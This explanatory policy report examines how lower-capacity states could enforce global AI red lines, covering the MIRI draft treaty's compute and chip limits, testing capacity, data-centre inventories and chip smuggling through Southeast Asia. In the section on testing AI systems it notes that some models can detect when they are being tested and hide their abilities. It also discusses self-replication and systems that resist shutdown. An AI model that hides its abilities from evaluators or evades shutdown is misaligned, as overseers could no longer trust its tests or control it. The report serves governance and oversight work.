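# Technical assistance and capacity building for enforcing AI red lines in lower-capacity states

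## What are AI red lines, and what would they ask of every state?

An AI red line is a prohibition on an AI behaviour, use or kind of development that applies whatever the benefits, unlike most AI regulation, which weighs risks against benefits and attaches conditions. Advocates of global red lines model them on arms control treaties and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Like those treaties, a global ban on some form of AI would need a prohibition regime, meaning the agreement itself, the international bodies that run it and the national laws that give it legal force in each country.

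Enforcing red lines at the national level is hard for many governments. A lower-capacity state lacks the staff, equipment, laws or money to carry out a particular duty, though it may carry out others well. For example, a country can have capable courts but nobody who knows how to test a language model. Other states can offer technical assistance, which is help with a defined task such as drafting a statute, or capacity building, which aims to strengthen the state's own abilities for the long term. How much of this help a state would need to enforce a ban depends on what the ban forbids.

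### Bans on use, behaviour and development

A ban on use restricts what people do with AI. If a treaty outlaws mass surveillance with AI, a camera network might still be capable of tracking everyone in a city, but police forces and companies would be forbidden to use it that way.

A ban on behaviour restricts the AI system itself, so the developer has to comply with it. A common example is a ban on uncontrolled self-replication, in which an AI system copies or improves itself without human approval. The developer would have to build the system so that it never does this, even when a user tells it to. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, says developers should have to show before release that a system will not cross the red line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant has to demonstrate a very low probability of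 failure. The post acknowledges that developers of many current language-model systems probably cannot show this.

A ban on development forbids making certain systems at all, for instance by outlawing training runs that use more than a fixed amount of computation. It therefore takes effect before anyone can test the finished system. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society campaign that began in September 2025, sorts red lines into uses and behaviours only, though its examples of behaviour include a ban on developing systems that humans cannot immediately shut down. A year later, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the campaign's organisers came closer to a development ban when they urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

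Red lines differ in how easily a state could tell that someone has crossed them. A tester can look for self-replication because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" by an AI system is much harder to identify, because a system that gathers computing resources to finish a harmless job looks much like one that gathers them for itself. The OECD site's post suggests setting separate boundaries for clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. Until someone does that work, a national prosecutor has little basis for charging anyone.

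### The Global Call and its deadline

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage the Global Call, which they launched on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. Signatories urged governments to have an agreement on red lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 90 organisations and 300 prominent figures have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize. The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats rather than endorsing a particular list.

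The organisers planned for less than their headline demand. They hoped that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly would invite negotiations, or that a group of willing states would launch them through a joint ministerial statement. By late November 2026 governments had clearly not met the headline demand, and they do not appear to have met the smaller goal either. On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states needed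 to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Existing rules are partial. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including public social scoring, but only within the EU. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, requires the states that join it to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not legally binding. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

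The declarations of autumn 2026 add political weight but no enforcement mechanism that a small state could use. Gill said that 32 states and the European Commission backed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier AI models, the most capable systems of the day. At Bridgetown, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had backed the Paris declaration, issued the same month. The Government of the Netherlands classifies that declaration as a diplomatic statement in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

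Governments disagree about whether the UN should have a large role in this. At a Security Council meeting in September, Michael Kratsios, who advises the US president on science, said that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on civilian AI over American and European objections, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, and Russia's deputy envoy told the state outlet Sputnik that the sharpest disagreement was over technology sharing and development assistance (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). This is only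 Russia's account, but it suggests that help for poorer states would be a contested clause in any red-lines treaty and could not be left to the annexes.

Negotiations on a single use of AI, autonomous weapons, have also gone slowly. UN bodies have discussed these weapons since 2013, and in November 2026 Guterres was still calling for talks on a binding instrument to start.

### The most detailed draft of a ban

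Detailed terms for a red line can be found only in proposals. In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a complete treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the term "artificial superintelligence" to mean an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presents the treaty text as an illustration, describes the numbers in it as best guesses and acknowledges that the political will to adopt it is missing.

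The central limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training repeatedly adjusts a model's millions or billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The draft's main thresholds are as follows.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros, training is illegal. For further training of models that already exist the ceiling is 10^23.
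- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run before it starts, with the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

The upper limit is below the training compute of systems that companies had already released. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

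The draft also regulates hardware, because inspectors can count chips, whereas operations leave no trace once a run is over. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, meaning any hardware that matches the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. Groups of chips that exceed 16 H100-equivalents may operate only in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no private individual could reach the limit, but MIRI's *Summary* notes that it is close to the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

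The two limits complement each other. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take a little over a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the prohibited level, which is a hundred times higher. The table gives the paper's figures for larger clusters and the expected date by which authorities will have registered clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
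|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Better algorithms would make compute thresholds less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take little more than 10^22 after four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. In an emergency, the head of its technical body may change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, and national officials would have to keep up with the changes.

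### What the draft asks of smaller parties

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. It decides by consensus, approves surprise inspections and can amend the treaty for all parties. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. Council members also fund the regular budget of the common institutions. A small state would have no vote and would pay nothing towards that budget.

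Its duties at home would be nearly the same as those of a large one. Each party has to:

- find all its clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and submit a register within 120 days, then update it at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for approval;
- create or empower an agency that stays in touch with researchers near the forbidden areas and penalises violations, and change its laws where necessary;
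- protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum;
- open a suspected site within 24 hours when the council orders a surprise inspection;
- acknowledge another party's complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days.

The text is least consistent about the duty to register clusters. Article V allows 120 days for all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but the timetable in Appendix D gives authorities up to two years to find the smallest ones. The appendix is more believable because small clusters are the hardest to detect. A lower-capacity state that took the two years would breach Article V.

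None of the draft's fifteen articles guarantees such a state money, equipment, training or staff. Appendix D lets a country looking for its own clusters "optionally enlist external assistance", but names no one who would have to supply it. Elsewhere the draft has foreign personnel accompany domestic authorities during inspections and chip transfers, and obliges parties, particularly the United States and China, to help implement the checks on research. Those provisions would bring expertise into the country, but their purpose is to satisfy other governments, and the expertise could leave with the inspectors. The inducements Scher and colleagues mention for joining are security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work.

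A state that fails to enforce the limits could face serious consequences. Under Article II, an unauthorised training run that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article XII lets parties respond to credible evidence of such an attempt, by a state or any other actor, with measures ranging from sanctions to cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. A government that had merely overlooked a company's training run on its own soil could become a target of these measures. This seems a strong reason for the draft to provide for assistance, and its failure to do so is a real gap.

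### The tasks any ban gives a state

The MIRI text is one possible design, but any serious ban would include most of its domestic duties. The Global Call's organisers likewise expect national governments to turn a treaty into domestic law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. Together, these duties amount to seven tasks.

A state has to pass a law, because a treaty rarely gives a court enough to convict a company. It has to name a national authority, the office that carries out the treaty at home and deals with its international body. It has to monitor chips, data centres, developers and systems, which means continually gathering information on them. It has to inspect sites and records and evaluate systems, including through capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. When it finds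 a violation, it has to stop or penalise it, which is called enforcement. Finally, it has to report, so that other states can check that it keeps its obligations. This checking is called verification, and in many treaties an inspectorate, an international body with its own staff, does part of it.

The content of each task changes with the kind of red line.

| Task | Development (training above a compute limit) | Behaviour (uncontrolled self-replication) | Use (mass surveillance) |
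|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law | Ban large runs; make owners declare chips | Require proof of safety before release | Ban the practice, for public bodies too |
| Name an authority | Office that keeps the chip register | Regulator that licenses systems | Regulator independent of the police |
| Gather information | Chip sales, imports, electricity use | Systems on the market, incident reports | Public contracts, complaints |
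| Inspect | Data centres | Developers' test records and safeguards | Users' systems and logs |
| Evaluate | Check the size and method of a run | Test the system itself | Establish what a system was used for |
| Act on violations | Halt the run, seize chips, prosecute | Withdraw the system, penalise the developer | End the programme, penalise the user |
| Report | Clusters, transfers, large runs | Test results and incidents | Cases and penalties |

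In a country with few AI chips, officials enforcing a compute limit would mostly have to convince others that they had searched properly and found little. Enforcing a ban on certain AI behaviours would require more technical judgement. Even if developers carry the burden of proof, someone has to be able to tell when the proof is bad, and a state without such people would have to rely on tests by another government or an international body. Enforcing a ban on mass surveillance requires less computer science and more of the work that courts, auditors and data-protection offices already do. Those bodies must also be independent, since the most likely violator is often the government that signed the treaty.

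## Which capacities do most states lack?

It makes sense to assess a state's capacity to enforce red lines one task at a time, although the evidence is much better for some tasks than for others. Writers on AI and development often refer to an "AI divide" between countries with and without access to AI, but this is little help in judging who could enforce a red line, because using AI takes different skills from policing it.

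### Testing AI systems

Testing is probably the scarcest capacity. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in July that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. At the Bridgetown summit in November, Guterres likewise said that many countries lack the expertise and resources to assess AI systems, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

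The Panel's finding is a judgement by experts, not a count of testers. The Panel also claims that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, but it cites a journal article from 2024, and some of those governments have probably hired people since. The finding is still believable because the Panel's reasons why testing is hard apply even to rich governments. Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests, and some can detect when they are being tested, so they could hide their abilities. Tests that make a system act in a realistic environment are more informative, but they cost more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have invested enough in them.

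A state that wants to test frontier models is therefore short of both skilled people and access to the models. Assistance can supply or train the people, but it cannot by itself secure access. A well-trained team in Accra could not make a Californian company open up its model unless a treaty or the American government required it to.

Few states have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. When governments founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024, its members were the European Union and nine states: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only state among them that the World Bank did not class as high-income. Membership is at best a rough guide to which states can test these systems, since some members joined before they had an institute and other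 countries, such as India, have announced one since.

The evidence for poorer countries is mostly testimony. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil-society organisations, surveyed activists around the world for a report on AI and human rights. In the chapter *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, an anonymous respondent describes "severe talent scarcity in Nigeria" and a lack of local experts who could audit companies' AI systems. Groups in Uganda and Tanzania reported the same shortage among their own staff. The respondents are campaigners, not regulators, so their accounts don't show how many testers a ministry employs, but a Nigerian regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool.

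In November the Panel followed its report with a brief on capacity building. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the brief finds that countries can build AI capacity in several ways and need not develop frontier models. It includes computing power, expertise, data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI as parts of that capacity, and recommends writing test sets with native speakers to check systems in local languages. Guterres, who has proposed a global fund for AI capacity building, also wants countries to be able to test AI safety in their local contexts, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

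This is sensible advice about benefiting from AI, which is the brief's subject, but enforcing a red line is a different job. A health ministry needs to know whether a diagnostic tool works on its own patients, and local doctors can help it find out. An authority that enforces a ban on self-replication needs to know whether a system can copy itself to another computer, and the answer is unlikely to depend much on the country. It would therefore be wasteful for 190 governments to run the same test. Most of them need people who can read another body's results critically, which takes a much smaller team than running the test.

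### Finding the computing power

The Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. The figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), which uses public data on about 500 systems up to March 2025. The dataset is closer to a sample than to a ranking of the largest 500, because it includes any system the researchers could find that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it started up. They estimate that it covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. They still believe the national shares are broadly representative, but warn that these may change dramatically.

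A newer inventory in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) found that the United States had 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2024, or 67%. This share is lower than the one Pilz and colleagues found, but they measured computing speed rather than electrical capacity, so the difference does not mean that the American share fell. North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region host over 90% of the leading companies' projected AI capacity, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026).

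A national authority can learn as much from the newer inventory's method as from its results. Xie and colleagues reviewed more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence and identified 9,946 data centres of all types. They found site-specific public evidence of AI use for only 181. Published records rarely show whether a building is used mainly for AI or for ordinary web hosting, so they trained a statistical model on features such as power capacity and cooling to classify other sites. Where evidence was missing, they recorded the site as unresolved, not as free of AI.

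These researchers could not compel anyone to answer their questions. A government can gain that power by passing a law, and a clerk with a legally binding questionnaire might then learn more in a month than the researchers could from years of press releases. A government without such a law is in much the same position as the researchers, however many engineers it employs.

Other states could also help by sharing sales records. The Panel notes that a single company has 80% or more of the market at several steps of the supply chain, as Nvidia does in chip design and TSMC does in advanced chip production. A few foreign firms therefore already have much of the information a small country needs about chips on its territory.

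### Passing laws and punishing violations

Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the Panel, which cites a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. This is a weak measure of legal capacity, because a strategy does not give officials the power to enter a building or fine a company. The low figure suggests that many governments have paid little attention to AI, but a state without a strategy can still pass a short law banning one practice.

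Many governments that have paid attention to AI chose not to legislate. A CIVICUS survey lists India, Saudi Arabia and Singapore among the countries that adopted non-binding principles or codes, and Brazil was still debating a bill when the survey appeared. These choices reflect a preference for light rules, which technical assistance is unlikely to change. Lack of money does not explain the choices, since Singapore and Saudi Arabia are rich.

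A state can pass a law and still fail to enforce it. A respondent to the same survey said that Kenya may not fully enforce its existing data protection law, and that oversight bodies there and elsewhere in Africa often lack independence. In 2024, Argentina's government set up a unit to use AI for security, including surveillance of social media. According to Juan Manuel García, a consultant whom CIVICUS interviewed, the government did not answer several organisations' freedom-of-information requests about how the unit works. If a treaty banned mass surveillance with AI, training more computer scientists would not make a government disclose how it uses the technology.

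### Taking part in negotiations

The Panel also cites UNCTAD's figure that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, are not engaged in major AI governance discussions. The number dates back to at least 2024, when it appeared in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN's AI Advisory Body. The advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them and seven were party to all. It did not count two General Assembly resolutions or the 2021 UNESCO recommendation.

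The figure shows that 118 countries were outside a particular set of agreements two years ago, not that their governments are silent. Gill told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year before. In November, 183 states voted or formally abstained on the Russian draft resolution.

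Negotiating how inspectors may copy a company's records takes far more technical staff than giving a speech or casting a vote. Countries that cannot send such staff will probably end up with duties that others wrote for them, as small parties would under the MIRI draft.

### Sorting states by exposure

How much a missing capacity matters depends on what a country hosts, what passes through it and which AI systems people there use. The table gives one example of each situation. Many states, including Singapore, are in more than one.

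| Exposure | Example | Capacity that matters most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts large data centres | Malaysia | Learning who uses the chips and for what | The customers may be abroad |
| Chips pass through | Singapore | Customs checks and prosecution of false declarations | Paperwork may conceal the final buyer |
| Mainly uses foreign systems | Tanzania | Independent oversight of public bodies and companies | The violator may be the government |

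Amazon and Microsoft have announced or opened cloud regions in Malaysia, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A cloud region is a group of data centres from which a provider rents out computing power to customers anywhere. As Pilz and colleagues point out, a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. Malaysian officials could count every chip in a building and still not know whether a customer in a third country was training a forbidden model on them. They would need the legal power to make a foreign provider disclose its large customers, and inspectors who could judge whether the disclosure was accurate. They have less need for their own laboratory to test frontier models.

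It is unclear which other countries belong in this group. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) selects 24 major data-centre countries by existing capacity and expected growth. Its list includes Greece, Luxembourg and South Africa but not Malaysia. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 data centres in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt, but does not show how many contain AI chips.

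Size is also a poor guide, because even a country with modest data centres would need close monitoring if a red line were set well below the frontier. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argued that countries in the global South could host data centres able to train the most capable models, which by one estimate then needed at least 10 megawatts. That figure is now out of date for the frontier, since by March 2025 the leading system, xAI's Colossus, drew about 300 megawatts, according to Pilz and colleagues. Colossus had 200,000 chips, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site could run some 6,700 H100s, which at full speed would reach 10^24 FLOP, the prohibited level in the MIRI draft, in about two days.

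A country that chips only pass through has a narrower job, and it can do much of it with existing law. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The men allegedly lied to the suppliers about who would end up with the servers, which prosecutors could charge without an AI statute. But the case required investigators who could follow a shipment through several companies, and a poorer port state might not have them.

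Most African countries mainly use AI rather than develop it. More than half of the continent's data centres are in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, and African businesses and researchers have had to rely on foreign cloud services, usually European or American, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*. In Tanzania, a respondent to the CIVICUS survey complained that neither government nor companies disclose when, where and how they deploy AI. Across all countries in the survey, 45% of respondents named such secrecy as an obstacle. This lack of disclosure is the most important gap for a ban on mass surveillance, and independent oversight bodies could close much of it.

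Bans on an AI system's behaviour place the greatest burden on countries that have AI developers to license, and few do. According to the Panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. But anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A country without an AI industry would therefore still need some way to investigate a tip-off.

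National income is a weak predictor of which capacities a state lacks. Japan is rich and has plenty of cloud computing, but its first AI law carries no monetary penalties, according to a law firm's note that CIVICUS cites. The United Kingdom was among the first countries to set up an AI safety institute, yet Pilz and colleagues describe its role in AI supercomputers as marginal. Adding legal penalties can also take less time than training staff. Japan's parliament could add fines in a single session, whereas Nigeria would need years to train enough auditors.

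Tanzania would hardly need permanent data-centre inspectors, but it would still have to search for chips if the limit were as low as the 16 H100s in the MIRI draft. At Colossus's power use per chip, 16 H100s would draw about 24 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply, so an unreliable grid does not rule them out. A visiting team that checked import records and a few likely sites every year or two might be enough.

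## Could weak monitoring in a few states defeat a global ban?

A trained AI model is a file, and whoever holds it can send copies anywhere. So a ban on development fails if one forbidden project finishes in any country, even if all the others comply. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that a halt must cover every state. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would take the lead, probably within a couple of years.

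That developer would probably work in a rich country with plenty of engineers. The worry about lower-capacity states is instead that a developer who could not escape notice at home might move the project to a country that nobody checks. Four things would then have to happen.

1. The project moves to a weakly monitored state, or rents computing power there.
2. It gets enough chips, electricity and skilled people.
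3. Neither the host government nor a foreign one detects it early.
4. Nobody stops it before training ends.

The plan needs all four, so a control that works at any one of them is enough to defeat it.

### Where local capacity matters

The host state has little control over the supply of chips, which the exporting country and the manufacturer can cut off. Once a shipment has arrived, though, local customs officers and inspectors are best placed to check that it stays where the buyer said it would. Local utilities can also help detect data centers by their electricity use. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that xAI's Colossus used, 1,000 chips draw about 1.5 megawatts and 100,000 chips draw about 150 megawatts. The local utility would know about both sites, but only the larger one would attract attention abroad.

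Skilled people may be the hardest input to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. The governments of the countries where these people live can track them more easily than the host state can. But staff don't need to travel to the host state, because they can run a cluster there over the internet.

Local capacity matters most for detection and response. Foreign intelligence services can find very large computing sites, but the useful evidence of medium-sized ones is in import declarations, electricity bills and leases, which a host government can demand and outsiders usually cannot. The host is also the only government that can lawfully cut the power or seize the chips the same day. Other states would have to persuade it, impose sanctions or use force.

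### How small could a forbidden project be?

The MIRI draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so a realistic figure for an H100 is about 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 4 × 10^14, less than half its full speed. A cluster of 1,000 chips would then need 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need about five years. (The draft's own figure of two years assumes full speed.)

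Better algorithms shorten these times. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, the same capability takes one twenty-seventh of the computation after three years. Sixteen chips could then reach it in about 67 days, or in about 8 days if the yearly cut were sixfold. The table also includes a run of 10^26 FLOP, a level that the largest training runs had probably passed by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

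| Capability of a run that now takes | H100s | Time now | In three years, at 3x a year | In three years, at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 5 years | 67 days | 8 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 | 8 years | 107 days | 13 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16 | 495 years | 18 years | 2.3 years |

Companies have already released models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden run of that size would break the treaty but might not produce anything new. A run that matched the frontier of early 2026 would be more worrying. Sixteen chips remain too few to make this practical even on the faster assumption, but 1,000 chips become enough within three years. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $30 million, which most individuals could not afford but a company or government easily could. A site drawing 1.5 megawatts to run them would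 be easy to overlook from abroad.

In the sixfold case, a fixed threshold would also become too high. After three years, the 16-chip run would take only 4.6 × 10^21 operations, which is below the level at which the draft requires a report. The run would be legal unless officials had lowered the threshold by then.

The table assumes that the chips run without interruption, that the job fits on the cluster, and that whoever runs it has the best methods available. It also assumes that algorithms keep improving under a ban, although the MIRI draft restricts the research that improves them. Finally, it assumes that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones.

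Researchers disagree widely about the pace. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives more exactly as 2.83-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a range of twofold to sixfold. Several newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, thinks the yearly reduction is severalfold and possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold by one method, but the individual values range from 2 to 400 and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". The highest overall estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, depends on weights chosen by judgement. At sixtyfold a year, 16 chips would need only 12 minutes after three years, which is a good reason not to extrapolate that estimate so far.

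Other evidence suggests slower progress. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the algorithmic improvements that all developers share raised efficiency only 7.5-fold while training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. If compute grew about fivefold a year, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report*, that growth took a little over five years, and the shared improvements raised efficiency roughly 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a project starting three years from now would still need about a year and a half with sixteen chips. But the same paper found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability, so the time needed depends heavily on whose methods a hidden project has.

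The 16-chip rows are the least reliable because past improvements may not work at that scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If this is typical, a small cluster would gain much less than the table implies. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were doing large runs. Under a compute limit, they would look for methods that suit small ones.

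Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A monitoring system designed for clusters of 1,000 chips could therefore become inadequate with little warning.

### Chips that went missing in third countries

There seems to be no public case of a developer moving a forbidden training project to a poorly monitored country, and no global treaty yet forbids such projects. The nearest evidence comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have evaded these controls on a large scale, often by sending chips through Southeast Asia.

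Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock. The researchers used two methods. The first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each might sell. The medians of the two methods, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close.

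The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are compatible with its result but provide little independent support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI's vendor model also draws on CNAS's work.

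Prosecutors have so far tested little of this in court. The main cases are these.

| Company | Alleged route | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (employees) | Thailand | $2.5 billion of servers, of which the indictment explicitly places $510 million in China | US charges |
| Earthmade Computer (owner) | Malaysia, Singapore | Over $300 million of servers | US charges, October 2026 |
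| Aperia (an executive and others) | Singapore | About 10,000 H100s | Singapore fraud charges |
| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | US criminal investigation |

The Aperia executive pleaded not guilty, according to Hess's *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (2026). The 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case are the difference between the number the cloud company imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. A later press investigation estimated that 240,000 chips were diverted through a network linked to the company, but Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export law very seriously.

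American officials say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Fortune (2026) reported nearly $420 million in financial penalties over twelve months, but this is a poorer guide to chip smuggling because most of it came from two cases about chip-making equipment and design software. At the small end of the trade, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

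These cases show that buyers can obtain controlled chips in large numbers despite a powerful state's efforts to stop them. They are weaker evidence about hidden training in poor countries, because the chips were going to China, which has the electricity and engineers to use them and where selling them is legal. If China joined a ban and enforced it, much of this market would disappear. But even a small remaining market could matter, because 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, could perform 10^24 FLOP in under five days.

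Governments also responded slowly in these cases. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. The government had announced no charges when it disclosed its criminal investigation. In another case, a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips went to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and later turned up in Shanghai. The rack's Taiwanese maker did not publicly trace the serial numbers until 30 November 2026, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). That rack alone is several times over the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored site. A year-long investigation would end well after a month-long training run had finished, so it would be useful mainly for punishment.

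### Renting instead of smuggling

A developer can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could do this largely legally for years, including in Southeast Asia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude such rentals.

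Renting computing power makes the relocation argument stronger. The host country already has the chips and the electricity supply, and the project's staff can stay where they are. The provider has records of the contract and the customer's payments, but someone with legal authority has to request them.

The United States changed its position on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed,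 in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

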